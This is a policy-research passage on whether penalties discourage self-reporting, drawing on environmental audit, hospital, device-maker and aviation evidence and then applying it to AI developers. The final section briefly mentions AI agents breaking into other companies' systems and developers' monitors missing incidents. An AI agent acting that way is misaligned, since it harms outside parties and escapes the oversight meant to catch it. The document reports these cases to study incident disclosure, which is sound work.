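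A regulator can encourage firms to report their own violations by offering them fewer inspections, without changing any fine. But that offer also gives firms a reason to report trivial violations, and most of what they disclosed under the policy was minor.

### Being caught and being punished for a report

Inspections make it riskier for a firm not to report a violation, and the Audit Policy spares firms that report most of the punishment, so it would be surprising if inspections discouraged disclosure. The findings on inspections therefore support only the limited conclusion that firms report more when they expect to be caught and know that reporting will greatly reduce their fine. We can't infer from them how inspections would affect reporting if firms that reported still had to pay the full fine.

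State immunity laws provide a better test of whether penalties suppress disclosure, because they lower the penalty for what a firm reports. If firms disclose more when a state grants immunity, the threat of penalties must have been keeping some of them quiet. Short and Toffel's results and Stafford's both point to such an effect. In Stafford's data, immunity mattered about as much as a history of inspections. But states that passed these laws may have differed from others in ways that also affected disclosure, such as friendlier relations between industry and officials.

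Guerrero and Innes found that audit privilege and limited immunity from penalties tended to reduce toxic pollution, apparently by encouraging firms to audit themselves. Sweeping immunity increased pollution, which they attribute to firms having less reason to prevent it. These results fit the trade-off between reports and deterrence in Kaplow and Shavell's model.

A related study suggests that different kinds of pressure have different effects on firms that have promised to police themselves. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else* describes a 2010 study by Short and Toffel of hundreds of facilities under the air pollution law. Self-auditing firms complied better when regulators monitored them, but firms that began to police themselves only after the EPA threatened to punish them did not improve. The study measured compliance, not disclosure, but it would be reasonable to expect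 a firm that audits itself under threat to look less hard for problems.

### Disclosure since 2005

The number of disclosing companies rose until 2002, fell in 2003, peaked in 2005 and then fell for two years, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists. The EPA responded in 2008 by offering better terms to companies that had just bought a site and wanted to fix the previous owner's violations. These buyers have less to fear from disclosing than most companies because they didn't cause the violations.

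In 2015 the EPA moved most disclosures to an online system, eDisclosure, which processes routine cases automatically. Goldberg Segalla's *Changes in EPA Audit Policy Q&A Promotes Voluntary Self-Disclosure*, a law firm's summary of the 2021 guidance, reports that roughly 28,000 facilities disclosed violations between 1995 and 2020. Toffel and Short counted nearly 3,500 from 1997 to 2003, or about 500 a year. If the two counts are comparable, the annual rate must have nearly tripled after 2003. Simpler forms and the terms for new owners could explain much of that increase, so the increase is weak evidence that firms had become more candid.

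The current US administration has since changed the balance between threats and discounts. *Environmental Auditing and Penalty Mitigation under the Trump Administration*, an August 2025 analysis by the law firm Kelley Drye, describes an EPA that relies more on voluntary disclosure and less on adversarial enforcement. *The Trump EPA Is a Toothless Friend of Polluting Industries, Analysis Shows* (Aldhous, 2026) describes the agency as retreating from its role in protecting clean air and water. The EPA should now receive fewer disclosures if firms report themselves mainly because they fear being caught, and more if fear of punishment was holding them back.

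## What did polluters leave out when penalties were reduced?

A large number of disclosures is weak evidence of candour if firms report only minor matters. In May 2000 the EPA described use of its Audit Policy as widespread because about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. Pfaff and colleagues went through the case files to see what firms had disclosed.

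### GTE's batteries

In March 1998 an EPA newsletter described 600 violations at 314 facilities in 21 states. In 511 of them, the telephone company GTE had failed to tell state agencies and local fire departments about batteries filled with sulphuric acid, at 229 sites. The other 89 involved missing plans for preventing diesel fuel spills. The EPA then reached an agreement with ten other telecommunications companies covering 1,300 apparently similar violations at more than 400 facilities.

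Pfaff and colleagues guessed that most of the GTE sites were telephone switching stations and that the EPA had counted each battery as a separate violation. The reports did not disclose pollution, though they had some value because firefighters benefit from knowing that a building contains acid. GTE could presumably correct most of the violations by sending out notices. If the EPA's total of 2,700 facilities included all of these sites, telecommunications companies accounted for about a quarter of the total.

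### What the case files contained

The EPA gave the researchers paper copies of its files on self-disclosed violations from 1994 to 1999 (the earliest predate the final policy). For each case, they recorded which section of which law the firm had broken and chose the closest match from the EPA's list of violation types. They then compared these violations with those in the EPA's ordinary enforcement cases since 1994, some brought before the agency's administrative judges and others in federal court.

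Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the self-disclosed violations, but only 17.0% of those found through ordinary enforcement. GTE's batteries don't explain the difference. The study's percentages imply about 3,400 self-disclosed violations in total, and removing all 511 of GTE's would still leave the share of reporting and record-keeping failures at about 90%.

The definition of a reporting failure matters a little more. It left out some violation types on the EPA's list that also sound like paperwork, such as poor record-keeping and water suppliers' failures to notify the public. Including them would raise the share of reporting failures in the EPA's administrative cases to about 27%, still far below 91.5%.

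Assigning violation types required the researchers' judgement, but recording which law a firm had broken did not. The same pattern appears when violations are sorted by law. One section of the emergency planning law requires firms to notify local authorities of hazardous substances. Breaches of that section made up 58% of self-disclosed violations and 0.03% of those in administrative cases. Unauthorised discharges into water made up 0.03% of self-disclosed violations and 11% of those in administrative cases.

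Pfaff and colleagues also compared fines before any discount, as a measure of severity. The average was $5,674 for a self-disclosed violation, compared with $17,800 in administrative cases and $527,236 in federal court. The gap between self-disclosed and administrative cases also appeared within most of the individual laws:

| Law | Share of self-disclosed violations | Share in administrative cases | Average fine, self-disclosed | Average fine, administrative |
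|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency planning and chemical reporting | 72% | 11% | $6,825 | $13,847 |
| Hazardous waste | 9% | 13% | $468 | $20,537 |
| Toxic substances | 7% | 8% | $9,672 | $40,522 |
| Water pollution | 7% | 26% | $1,320 | $12,912 |
| Pesticides | 5% | 8% | $5,000 | $10,055 |
| Air pollution | 0.2% | 11% | $49,658 | $14,121 |

Air pollution is the exception, but its average for self-disclosed violations rests on only four of them.

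These averages are rough. A few very large fines pull up the figures for the EPA's own cases, so the gap between typical violations is probably smaller. About half of the ordinary cases had no fine on record, and the researchers left these out because conversations with EPA staff suggested that a blank did not mean zero. Counting every blank as zero would cut the administrative average to about $9,000, still well above $5,674.

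The EPA's priorities, rather than what firms withheld, may also explain some of the contrast, since an agency with few inspectors has good reason to pursue leaks ahead of missing forms.

### Why did firms disclose so few emissions?

Firms may have found serious violations and kept them secret. The policy gave them a reason to, because they still had to pay whatever they had saved by not complying. GTE owed little because it had saved only $52,264, and the EPA waived a punitive fine of $2.38 million. That left GTE paying about 2% of the total, so reporting was cheaper if it thought the EPA had more than about a 2% chance of finding out by itself.

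Suppose a plant saved $400,000 by not replacing a filter, and its fine would be that amount plus a punitive $100,000. Reporting would remove only the punitive part, so the plant would still owe 80% of the total and would gain by reporting only if its chance of being caught was above 80%. Doubling both parts of the fine wouldn't change that threshold. A firm making this calculation would report missing forms but not emissions violations, even if the fines were equally large.

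The EPA's data separated the two parts of the fine in only seven other self-disclosed cases. In five of them, the firm's savings were 2% or less of the total, which fits this explanation. But without the same breakdown for ordinary cases, Pfaff and colleagues couldn't test it properly.

The EPA could attract more reports by letting firms keep the money they saved by not complying, but some firms would abuse the offer. In the researchers' example, a firm that expects inspectors every December could turn off its scrubber each January and claim in November to have just discovered the fault.

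Serious violations also bring costs that regulators cannot waive. A firm that reports a problem must fix it, and replacing a filter costs much more than sending a notice. Neighbours may sue over a leak, but they are unlikely to sue because a firm failed to list a battery.

The suggestion that firms confess to minor violations as a distraction was speculation, but Pfaff and colleagues worried that the policy might do more harm than good if trivial confessions took up officials' time. The tactic could also backfire by making officials more suspicious. A former EPA attorney told Toffel and Short that the agency tended to treat a disclosure as a "red flag". One inspector told them she would be less suspicious of a firm that had disclosed a violation, while another said he would be more suspicious.

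The policy excludes violations involving serious harm, which could explain why polluters disclosed no violations like those the EPA took to federal court. It does not explain well why they disclosed almost no unauthorised discharges into water. The average administrative fine for these discharges was $15,333, so many were probably not serious enough for the policy to exclude.

Problems that a firm finds through legally required monitoring don't qualify for the full discount either, and the air and water laws require a lot of monitoring. A factory that samples its wastewater and sends the EPA the results has already disclosed any illegal discharge they show. Some of the EPA's ordinary cases may have started with these reports.

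Pfaff and colleagues doubted that compulsory reporting explained the pattern. If firms had confessed to emissions they should have reported earlier, the files would have contained many emissions violations paired with reporting failures, but most reporting failures appeared without an emissions violation. This suggests that few firms confessed late to emissions, but it doesn't show how many had reported them on time through the compulsory channel.

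Missing paperwork is also much easier to find than a leak. To look for leaks at its four Texas plants, Occidental Petroleum needed a team of technicians to monitor 140,000 points, which produced four to seven million pieces of data. Many firms may have audited their files thoroughly while hardly checking for leaks.

A firm that found a serious leak may have repaired it without telling anyone, leaving the regulator unaware that similar plants might have the same fault.

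A complete set of audit reports, including the findings that firms didn't disclose, could distinguish between these explanations. If 90% of all the findings were paperwork failures, the disclosures would be a fair sample of what firms knew. If the reports described leaks that firms never disclosed, later inspections could show whether the firms had repaired them. But firms have little reason to hand over such reports, and privilege laws exist to keep them confidential.

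The EPA's better terms for new owners, introduced in 2008, offer another test. If new owners disclose more leaks than long-standing owners of similar plants, the consequences of disclosure probably deterred some of the long-standing owners from reporting them. But buyers may also inspect plants more thoroughly than long-standing owners do, so researchers would need to know how carefully each group had inspected its plants.

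### Did firms that disclosed violations pollute less afterwards?

Even a report of a missing form could be useful to a regulator if the firms that send such reports go on to run cleaner plants. Toffel and Short tested this with the same 19,986 matched facilities they used to study inspections. They followed each one from two years before the disclosure to five years after it.

The study measured performance using "one-time releases" of toxic chemicals. These are releases outside normal operations, such as from a ruptured tank, and many industrial facilities must report them to the EPA each year. An audit might prevent some of them, for example by prompting a firm to maintain its equipment or repair the wall around a storage tank.

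After disclosing, facilities had 20% fewer of these releases than if they had followed the trend at the matched facilities. This was about 0.35 fewer a year for each facility, compared with an average of 1.7 before. The odds of having any such release in a given year fell by 43%.

The improvement was clear only at facilities with no violations or enforcement actions in the year of the disclosure or the two years before it. Their releases fell by 23%. At facilities with worse records, the estimated fall was 7%, which could easily have been due to chance. The difference between the two groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the study is stronger evidence of improvement at facilities with clean records than of no improvement at the others.

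The facilities reported the releases themselves, which is a weakness in a study of whether firms can be trusted to report. An audit would probably lead a facility to record more of its releases, in which case the true improvement was larger than 20%. But a facility that wanted to keep the regulator's goodwill might have recorded fewer. The official definition of releases also includes those during clean-up work and natural disasters, which have little to do with how well a plant is run.

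Toffel and Short found no difference in the two groups' trends before disclosure, which makes the comparison more convincing. However, they could not match facilities on the quality of their managers. A new environmental manager might both report an old violation and start maintaining the tanks properly. The regulator could then still treat the disclosure as a sign that the plant was improving, but the disclosure wouldn't have caused the improvement.

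Facilities with clean records had fewer accidental releases after they confessed to violations. That drop would be unexpected if they were using minor confessions as a distraction, so this explanation is less likely for them. It remains possible for facilities with poor records.

Regulators may not get the same improvement by ordering firms to audit themselves. In an interview with Stanford Social Innovation Review about her later work with Toffel, Short said that enforcement settlements now widely require firms to audit their own compliance. Her research indicated that this did not help.

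### Audits in Michigan

Toffel and Short studied firms that had disclosed violations, so they could not detect problems that firms had found and fixed without disclosing. In Michigan, however, a firm must notify the state before an audit if it wants immunity for what the audit finds. These notices identify plants that planned audits, whether or not they later disclosed anything.

Evans, Liu and Stafford (2011), in *Do Environmental Audits Improve Long-term Compliance?*, studied Michigan manufacturers subject to federal hazardous waste rules. They found that audits had no significant long-term effect on compliance or on the chance of an inspection. Their statistical model allowed for possible differences between plants that chose to audit and those that didn't.

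If many firms had been quietly fixing hazardous waste violations after audits, the audited plants should have complied better in later years. The result is therefore evidence against that explanation, but it is weak. A notice shows that a firm intended to audit, but the firm may not have done so carefully. Notices were also rare, which makes a modest effect hard to detect. In a related data set on Michigan facilities under the air pollution law, only 111 of 2,811 had filed one between 1998 and 2003.

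Another 2011 study, by Khanna and Widyawati, did find better compliance with the air pollution law at plants whose parent companies had audit programmes. Evans, Liu and Stafford (2012), in *Firm Decision-making Structure and Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, argue that the two results don't necessarily conflict. Khanna and Widyawati looked at plants owned by large listed companies, and measured compliance in the same period as the audits rather than years later. They also had to assume that every plant followed its parent company's policy. In the Michigan data, that assumption would have misclassified about one plant in ten.

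The Michigan study also found that plants with poor compliance records were less likely to audit. If the worst polluters seldom looked for problems, most disclosures would concern minor violations even if the firms that did audit reported everything they found. Pfaff and Sanchirico's theory of strategic ignorance would predict this lower rate of auditing, but it could also occur because badly run plants neglect audits along with everything else.

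## Do lawsuits and sanctions keep hospitals and device makers from reporting harm?

Polluters mainly worry about regulators, but a hospital that harms a patient also has to worry about being sued. Much of the research on candour in medicine is therefore about lawsuits, which count as "other costs" in the economic models, not as enforcement exposure. The medical research also makes it possible to compare what people say they would report with what they actually reported, which the environmental studies did not.

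### What hospital leaders and doctors say

In *Error Reporting and Disclosure Systems* (2005), Weissman, Annas and colleagues surveyed senior executives at 203 American hospitals in 2002 and 2003. They chose six states with different reporting laws, according to HealthDay. Massachusetts and Colorado required hospitals to report errors and let the public see some of the information. Pennsylvania and Florida also required reports but kept them confidential. Georgia and Texas did not require reporting at the time.

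More than two-thirds of the hospital executives said that compulsory reporting without confidentiality discourages staff from reporting incidents inside the hospital, according to Relias Media's *Mandatory error reporting systems concern hospitals*. At least three-quarters said that such reporting encourages lawsuits. Executives in states with confidential systems also said they were more likely to report certain incidents than those in states with public ones. This is consistent with the fall in Danish aviation reports after they became public. But the comparison covers only two states of each kind, too few to rule out that other differences between the states explain the result.

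The executives had an interest in the answer, since a public report can embarrass a hospital. Weissman and colleagues acknowledged these "institutional biases" (quoted in *Mandatory error reporting worries hospital leaders*) and mentioned some evidence that hospitals become more accepting of transparency once they are used to it. Consistent with this, executives in their survey from states with compulsory reporting were more favourable to non-confidential systems than those in other states, according to California Healthline's *Most Hospitals Do Not Support Mandated Medical Error Reporting Systems*. This may be because hospitals had feared such laws more than they needed to, or because the laws passed where hospitals objected least.

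More than 90% of the executives said their hospital would report a serious injury to the state, but far fewer said it would report a moderate or minor one.

Thomas Gallagher and colleagues surveyed 2,637 physicians for *US and Canadian physicians' attitudes and experiences regarding disclosing errors to patients* (2006). The physicians worked in Canada and in Washington and Missouri, two states that the American Medical Association considered to be in a malpractice crisis. Attitudes toward telling patients about errors were similar in the two countries. The Canadians should have been more supportive if fear of lawsuits were the main thing keeping doctors quiet. Infection Control Today reports that 98% of the physicians supported disclosing serious errors and 78% supported disclosing minor ones. Doctors who thought a lawsuit more likely were no less supportive, according to HospiMedica's *Some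 Doctors Hesitant to Disclose Medical Errors*. Gallagher told American Medical News (2006) that the culture of medicine probably mattered much more than the malpractice climate.

With 98% agreement on the principle, however, the two countries had little room to differ. The same survey also described an error to the doctors and asked what they would tell the patient, and their answers varied a lot. According to *Choosing your words carefully*, 19% would volunteer nothing about the cause, and 63% would give no specific information about how to prevent a repeat. Of the doctors whose scenario involved an obvious error, 51% would mention the error explicitly, compared with 32% of those given a less obvious one.

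On this measure the Canadians did disclose more. HospiMedica reports that doctors' beliefs about how disclosure affects malpractice risk also predicted how much they would say. So the legal climate may have little effect on whether doctors approve of disclosure but more on how much they reveal, although Canadian and American medicine differ in many other ways. These findings concern what doctors tell patients, and a doctor who is frank with a regulator may still be guarded with patients, or the reverse.

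### When hospitals began to admit errors

Until July 2001, the University of Michigan's hospitals usually passed malpractice claims to a defence lawyer. Under a new programme that began that month, they investigated claims first. If they found an error, they admitted it and offered compensation. Otherwise, they explained why they had found none and defended the claim.

*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compares claims before and after the program began, using data from 1995 to 2007. The monthly rate of new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient encounters, and the rate of lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75. The average cost of a lawsuit fell from about $406,000 to $228,000.

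The study had no comparison hospital, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years, possibly because the state had capped some damages in 1994. Two authors worked for the health system, one of them in its risk management department. But the health system's own actuaries had predicted a stable rate of claims, and the actual rate after the change was more than 25% lower.

These results are evidence that a hospital can admit errors without attracting more lawsuits, but they don't show that staff reported more errors. The paper measures reporting only by a yearly count of the incidents that reached the risk managers, including near misses and general concerns. The count rose almost sixfold, from 2,660 in the 2001 fiscal year to 15,650 in 2008. But it had already risen more than sevenfold between 1998 and 2001, before the programme existed, so something else was also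 encouraging staff to report.

Still, the number of reports kept rising even as each one became more likely to cost the hospital money, because a report could lead the hospital to tell a patient about an error and offer to pay. Individual doctors had less reason to worry, because the hospitals generally settled in their own name and doctors were rarely listed in the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal register of malpractice payments. Staff may report freely when the institution pays, so the rise in reports is weak evidence of how the institution would behave towards a regulator.

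The Michigan hospitals paid about 53 claims a year before the programme and 32 a year afterwards. Kachalia and colleagues acknowledged that readers might wonder from this drop whether the hospitals disclosed every error. They suggested other explanations, including fewer injuries and patients satisfied with an honest apology, but had no data to choose between them.

Studies of later programmes in Massachusetts concentrated on claims and costs. *Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism* (Mello, Kachalia and colleagues, 2017) found that only 5% of the harmful events in the programme led to a claim or lawsuit. When a hospital did pay compensation, the median payment was $75,000. Stanford Health Policy's *In patient injury cases, revealing facts & offering apology does not lead to increase in lawsuits* reports that the study covered 989 events between 2013 and 2015.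 It compares the $75,000 with a national median of about $225,000 for patients who won malpractice suits in 2015. That comparison makes the programme look better than it was if patients who win in court have worse injuries.

*Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018) used a stronger design, comparing four Massachusetts hospitals that had adopted the programme with similar hospitals that had not. Trends in new claims and defence costs improved at some of the four, and liability trends did not worsen at any of them. *Reassessing the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims* (LeCraw, Montanera and Mroz, 2023) re-examined the results and concluded that the statistics had three serious flaws. Even if the original analysis is right, a fall in claims would not show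 whether staff reported more errors.

Many American states have adopted a more limited remedy, apology laws, which stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in court. The Ohio Supreme Court has ruled that this protection covers even an apology that admits fault, according to MDedge. These laws are a form of privilege, so patients can still sue using other evidence, which they may even have learned about from the apology. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, a 2019 study of a malpractice insurer's claims by McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, found that apology laws did not generally reduce doctors' liability and that non-surgeons became more likely to face a lawsuit. It too measured claims, not how often doctors admitted errors.

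### Harm that hospitals don't record

*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (US Department of Health and Human Services Office of Inspector General, 2012) examined how much harm hospitals record for their own use. Reviewers searched the medical records of 780 patients who had left hospital in October 2008, all of them on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people. They found 302 cases in which medical care had harmed a patient, and the inspector general asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems contained them. The hospitals replied about 293 of the cases. Their systems had captured 40 (14%), including two of the 18 that led to death or permanent disability.

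No regulator was waiting for these reports. Medicare does require hospitals to track harm to patients, but the organisations that check compliance said they wouldn't examine a hospital's reporting system unless they came across signs of a problem. The inspector general asked hospital administrators why staff had not reported the other events:

| Administrators' explanation | Share of all harmful events |
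|---|---|
| Staff usually report this kind of event but did not this time | 25% |
| No perceptible error caused the event | 12% |
| The event was an expected outcome or side effect | 12% |
| The event caused little harm, or staff put it right | 11% |
| The event was not on the hospital's mandatory list | 9% |
| The event happens often in hospitals | 8% |
| Symptoms appeared only after the patient went home | 5% |
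| The patient had a history of similar events | 4% |
| No reason given | 2% |

The table doesn't list fear of punishment, but it shows only administrators' guesses about why their staff didn't report. A nurse who kept quiet because she was afraid of her manager is unlikely to have told him. If fear played a part, it was probably in the cases in the first row, where staff knew what to report and still didn't. The administrators suspected that those staff were short of time or assumed that a colleague would file the report.

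Some of the pattern is hard to explain by fear. Staff reported every patient fall in the sample but only one of 17 events involving catheters, such as infections. Someone can be blamed for a fall as easily as for an infection. More likely, falls were reported because hospitals train staff to report them and because a fall happens at a particular moment in front of witnesses. Many doctors may not have known they could report anything. *Risk managers, physicians, and disclosure of harmful medical errors* (2010) found that only 39% of physicians in a survey in Washington and Missouri knew of an error-reporting system at their hospital, compared with 81% of risk managers in a national survey. Nurses filed 31 of the 40 reports the inspector general found.

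The true share of recorded events may be somewhat higher than 14%. The inspector general noted that some hospitals might have withheld incident reports from the study for fear of liability.

Research elsewhere does find that medical staff are afraid. *Culture of Blame*, a study of two Croatian hospitals, found that staff scored low on a survey measure of whether they expect errors to be handled without punishment. Croatian hospitals have a legal duty to report certain serious events, but the 49 that filed full reports for 2014 reported only 17 such events in total. The study presumes that a culture of blame explains the low numbers but does not test other explanations, such as those in the American table.

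Many events go unreported even with no regulator watching, so comparing total harm with the reports a regulator receives can overstate the effect of enforcement. Suppose that 1,000 patients suffer harm, that hospitals' own systems capture 140 of the events, and that managers afraid of sanctions pass on only half of those. The regulator receives 70 reports. A researcher would find 93% of the events missing and might blame enforcement, but enforcement would account for only 70 of the 930 missing reports. Complete immunity for hospitals would double the number of reports and still leave the regulator unaware of 86% of the events.

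The example assumes that hospitals overlook harm innocently. They might also prefer not to know about it because an incident report could help a patient sue, as in Pfaff and Sanchirico's theory of strategic ignorance. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a follow-up study by the HHS Office of Inspector General of patients discharged in October 2018, attributed many of the omissions to narrow definitions of harm. A hospital might adopt a narrow definition to save work or to avoid creating evidence, and its records would look the same either way.

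Hospitals had captured 94 of 266 events (35%) in the follow-up, compared with 14% earlier. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals most often spotted these events by reviewing medical records (54%) or monitoring patients in real time (40%). Hospitals may therefore have become better at finding harm without their staff becoming any more willing to report it.

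### What hospitals pass on

About half of American states required hospitals to report certain kinds of harm in 2008. In the inspector general's first sample, hospitals reported three of the 35 events that met a state's requirements, although 90% of executives had told Weissman's team that their hospital would report a serious injury. Hospitals seem to have left the other events unreported mainly because they didn't know about them. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported to State Adverse Event Reporting Systems* found that most of the unreported events were also missing from the hospitals' internal systems.

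The follow-up, HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), gives a better idea of what hospitals do with events they have recorded. Of the 94 recorded events, 15 fell under a federal or state reporting requirement, and hospitals reported five of those. Two of the other ten contributed to patients' deaths. In one, a patient had waited five days for surgery to remove dying intestinal tissue, and the hospital couldn't tell the inspector general's staff whether anyone had reported the event.

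Fear of the consequences could explain some of these omissions, but the inspector general found more evidence of confusion. One hospital, for example, wrongly decided that a patient's infection was present on arrival and so did not have to be reported. The office also counted an event as unreported if the hospital said it didn't know whether it had reported it, so poor records may have inflated the number of omissions.

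Hospitals reported four of the nine events that federal rules required them to report, and one of the eight that they had to report to a state. (Two events fell under both.) Medicare can cut a hospital's payments if it doesn't regularly report certain infections. The higher federal rate is what one would expect if penalties for not reporting work, but the numbers are far too small to be sure. Hospitals also voluntarily reported seven of the 79 events that no rule covered, telling states, accreditation bodies and professional groups so that others could learn from them.

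In September 2025 the inspector general found that nursing homes had failed to report 43% of falls that caused a major injury and put a Medicare-enrolled resident in hospital, according to *Adverse Events*, the HHS Office of Inspector General's list of its studies. A home would almost certainly notice such a fall, so ignorance is unlikely to explain the missing reports. But the 43% does not distinguish between injuries that homes hid and injuries they forgot to report.

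### Late reports from device makers

Medical device manufacturers have 30 days to tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a device has malfunctioned or may have contributed to a death or serious injury. For the most urgent problems they have five working days. The deadline runs from the day the manufacturer learns of the event, so a manufacturer can't be late in reporting an event it doesn't know about.

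Everhart and colleagues measured the delays for a study that The BMJ published in March 2025. They took all manufacturers' initial reports from September 2019 to December 2022 and compared the date on which each manufacturer said it had learned of the event with the date on which the FDA received the report. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* gives the results:

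| Time from learning of the event to reporting it | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Date missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

BMJ Group says that more than 1.2 million reports missed the deadline, but that total includes the reports without a valid date, some of which may have been on time. About 600,000 were late according to the manufacturers' own dates.

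Reports of deaths were late least often, at 7%, compared with 13% for injuries and 14% for malfunctions. This is only weak evidence that companies weren't holding back the most damaging news, because manufacturers often file deaths as injuries or malfunctions, as MedTech Dive notes. Late reports were also more common for the riskiest class of device, at 22.4% of reports with valid dates, compared with 6.9% for the least risky.

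Three companies sent in more than half of the late reports: Becton Dickinson (BD) with 25.2%, Medtronic with 19.5% and Dentsply with 10.1% (Schneider, 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*). If fear of the FDA were delaying reports across the industry, the late ones would presumably have come from many more of the 3,028 manufacturers in the study.

BD's explanation suggests that enforcement can increase reporting. A spokesperson told MedTech Dive that after an inspection in March 2020, the company reviewed 2 million service records and found events in them that it then reported. If so, the inspection led to roughly 150,000 of the late reports. Without it, BD would have appeared more punctual, but the FDA would have known less. The company has an obvious interest in this account, but it fits the evidence on polluters, who also tended to disclose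 more after inspections.

Another 7% of the late reports concerned a single glucose monitor. Its manufacturer filed other reports on the device on time throughout the period, but filed all the late ones in the month it issued a recall. It may have held them back until the recall removed any reason to, or it may have found them while investigating the fault. Everhart and colleagues couldn't tell why reports in general were late, but wrote that some manufacturers might be knowingly withholding information, while others might need time to verify what had happened.

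In 2021, Philips recalled more than 15 million sleep apnoea machines and ventilators because the foam inside them was breaking down. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette and ProPublica found that the company had long had evidence of problems and had accumulated thousands of reports before it notified the FDA. Immunity from FDA penalties alone might not have made Philips report sooner, because it would still have faced a recall and lawsuits from customers.

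Everhart and colleagues thought the FDA's enforcement was too weak. They warned that it might give manufacturers "the impression that late reporting will be tolerated", and recommended warning letters followed by further action. They didn't compare manufacturers facing different levels of enforcement, so this is a judgement rather than a finding. But the late reports offer some support for it. Each one shows that the manufacturer broke the rule, yet manufacturers filed about 400,000 of them more than six months after learning of the event. They would probably have been more reluctant to do so if they had expected a serious penalty for lateness.

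Heavier penalties for lateness could therefore lead more companies to report within 30 days, but they could also give a company that had already missed the deadline a stronger reason to say nothing, or to enter a later date for when it learned of the event. The FDA would find this concealment difficult to spot. An event that a manufacturer never reports is missing from the BMJ study's figures, so that manufacturer has a better record in them than one that reports a year late.

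## What explains the differences, and do the findings apply to AI developers?

The findings from the four industries seem at first to conflict. Dutch air traffic controllers filed half as many reports after a prosecution, while American polluters reported their own violations more often where inspectors had visited more often.

| Industry | Who reports | What they report | Which exposure varied | Effect on reporting | Strength of the design |
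|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Mostly pilots and controllers | Errors and near misses | Prosecution, discipline, publicity | Fell with prosecution and publicity, rose with protection | Fairly weak: before-and-after comparisons, with several changes at once |
| Workplace safety | Employers | Injuries | Use of injury records to choose inspections; fines for bad records | Fell with the records check, rose with the fines | Moderate: a comparison group, but no count of true injuries |
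| Environment | Firms | Their own violations | Inspections; state immunity laws | Rose with both | Moderate: large samples, but nothing random |
| Medicine | Staff, hospitals, device makers | Harm and malfunctions | Mostly lawsuits and publicity | Unclear | Weak: surveys and counts without a comparison |

Much of the conflict between the findings disappears if we look at whether reporting or staying silent led to punishment. People reported less when a report could get them punished, as when OSHA used injury records to choose its targets, and more when they could be punished for not reporting, as when OSHA fined employers for incomplete logs. Most enforcement creates both risks, and five features of a scheme could determine which has the stronger effect.

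### The chance of being caught anyway

The chance of discovery explains most of the increases in disclosure. Polluters with a history of inspections disclosed more, as did large employers, where injuries have more witnesses. It doesn't explain the decreases, because Dutch controllers were no harder to catch after the prosecution than before.

In AI, the chance of discovery depends on where an event happens. An AI agent that breaks into another company's systems leaves traces that outsiders can find. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reports that an independent laboratory found agent activity from March 2026, two months earlier than any incident developers had disclosed. An episode inside a developer's own network leaves no such traces. The economic models therefore predict that a developer will report the break-in more readily than the internal episode, even if both reveal the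 same flaw.

AI developers also fail to report some problems because they haven't detected them, as happened in American hospitals. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the runs behind two of its reported cases, and Anthropic's first scan missed one of four incidents.

Outsiders could find more safety problems if developers let them test for them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, notes that companies' terms of service often prohibit independent safety research, so a researcher who finds a flaw risks a ban or legal action. The report favours legal protection for these researchers. If AI developers respond to the risk of discovery as polluters did, such protection would also lead developers to report more flaws themselves, since someone else might find them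 first.

### Whether the individual or the firm pays

The sharpest fall in reporting in the table came from people who feared for themselves. But firms held back too. Plants that might face a records check reported fewer injuries, and polluters disclosed more in states that promised them immunity. The aviation evidence can't settle how much the difference between individuals and firms matters, because some aviation programmes protected both. The American reporting programmes that followed a series of crashes in the mid-1990s protected airlines as well as aviators, according to a 2021 Wall Street Journal article quoted in a post on Econlib.

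The AI Act's fines apply to companies, so evidence about pilots who fear punishment is a better guide to whether an engineer will tell her manager about a problem than to whether the company will tell the AI Office.

Fines under the AI Act could also be much larger than those in the other industries, which mostly ranged from a few thousand dollars to several million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. The Commission is unlikely to impose the maximum on a company that comes forward, but none of the studies covered firms facing potential fines that large.

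### Violations and hazards

The economic models predict that the threat of enforcement most strongly suppresses voluntary reports of hazards that break no rule. The evidence hardly tests this prediction, because polluters reported violations, and employers and hospitals mostly reported harm that had already happened.

Aviation schemes collect reports of near misses, but a pilot in a near miss has often broken a rule as well. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking* examines 2,208 voluntary reports from European pilots and finds that their frequency varied with whether the pilot had made a slip, misjudged the situation or committed a violation. Pilots may have been more willing to report some of these than others, or some may happen more often.

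This gap in the evidence matters a great deal for AI, because much of the information that developers have and the AI Office lacks is about unsolved hazards.

Nuclear regulators get around the problem by listing harmless failures that operators must report. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) gives the example of an American utility that notified its regulator in 2024 because a plant's secondary containment had not worked for eight hours. An operator that reports a listed event follows a routine and admits relatively little.

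AI has no comparable routine. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses. A list would also be hard to write because, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), there is less agreement on what an AI evaluation should measure than on airworthiness standards.

### Penalties for silence

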